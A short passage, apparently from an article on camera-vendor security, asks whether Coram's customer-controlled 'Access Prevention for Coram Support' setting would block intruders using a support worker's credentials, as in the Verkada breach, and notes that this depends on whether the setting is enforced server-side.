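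One Coram setting, "Access Prevention for Coram Support", bears directly on how the Verkada hackers got in. A customer's administrators can turn it on. If Coram's servers enforce it even against Coram's own administrators, an intruder with a support worker's password would see nothing from that customer. If it only hides a button from support staff, it wouldn't have stopped the Verkada hackers.
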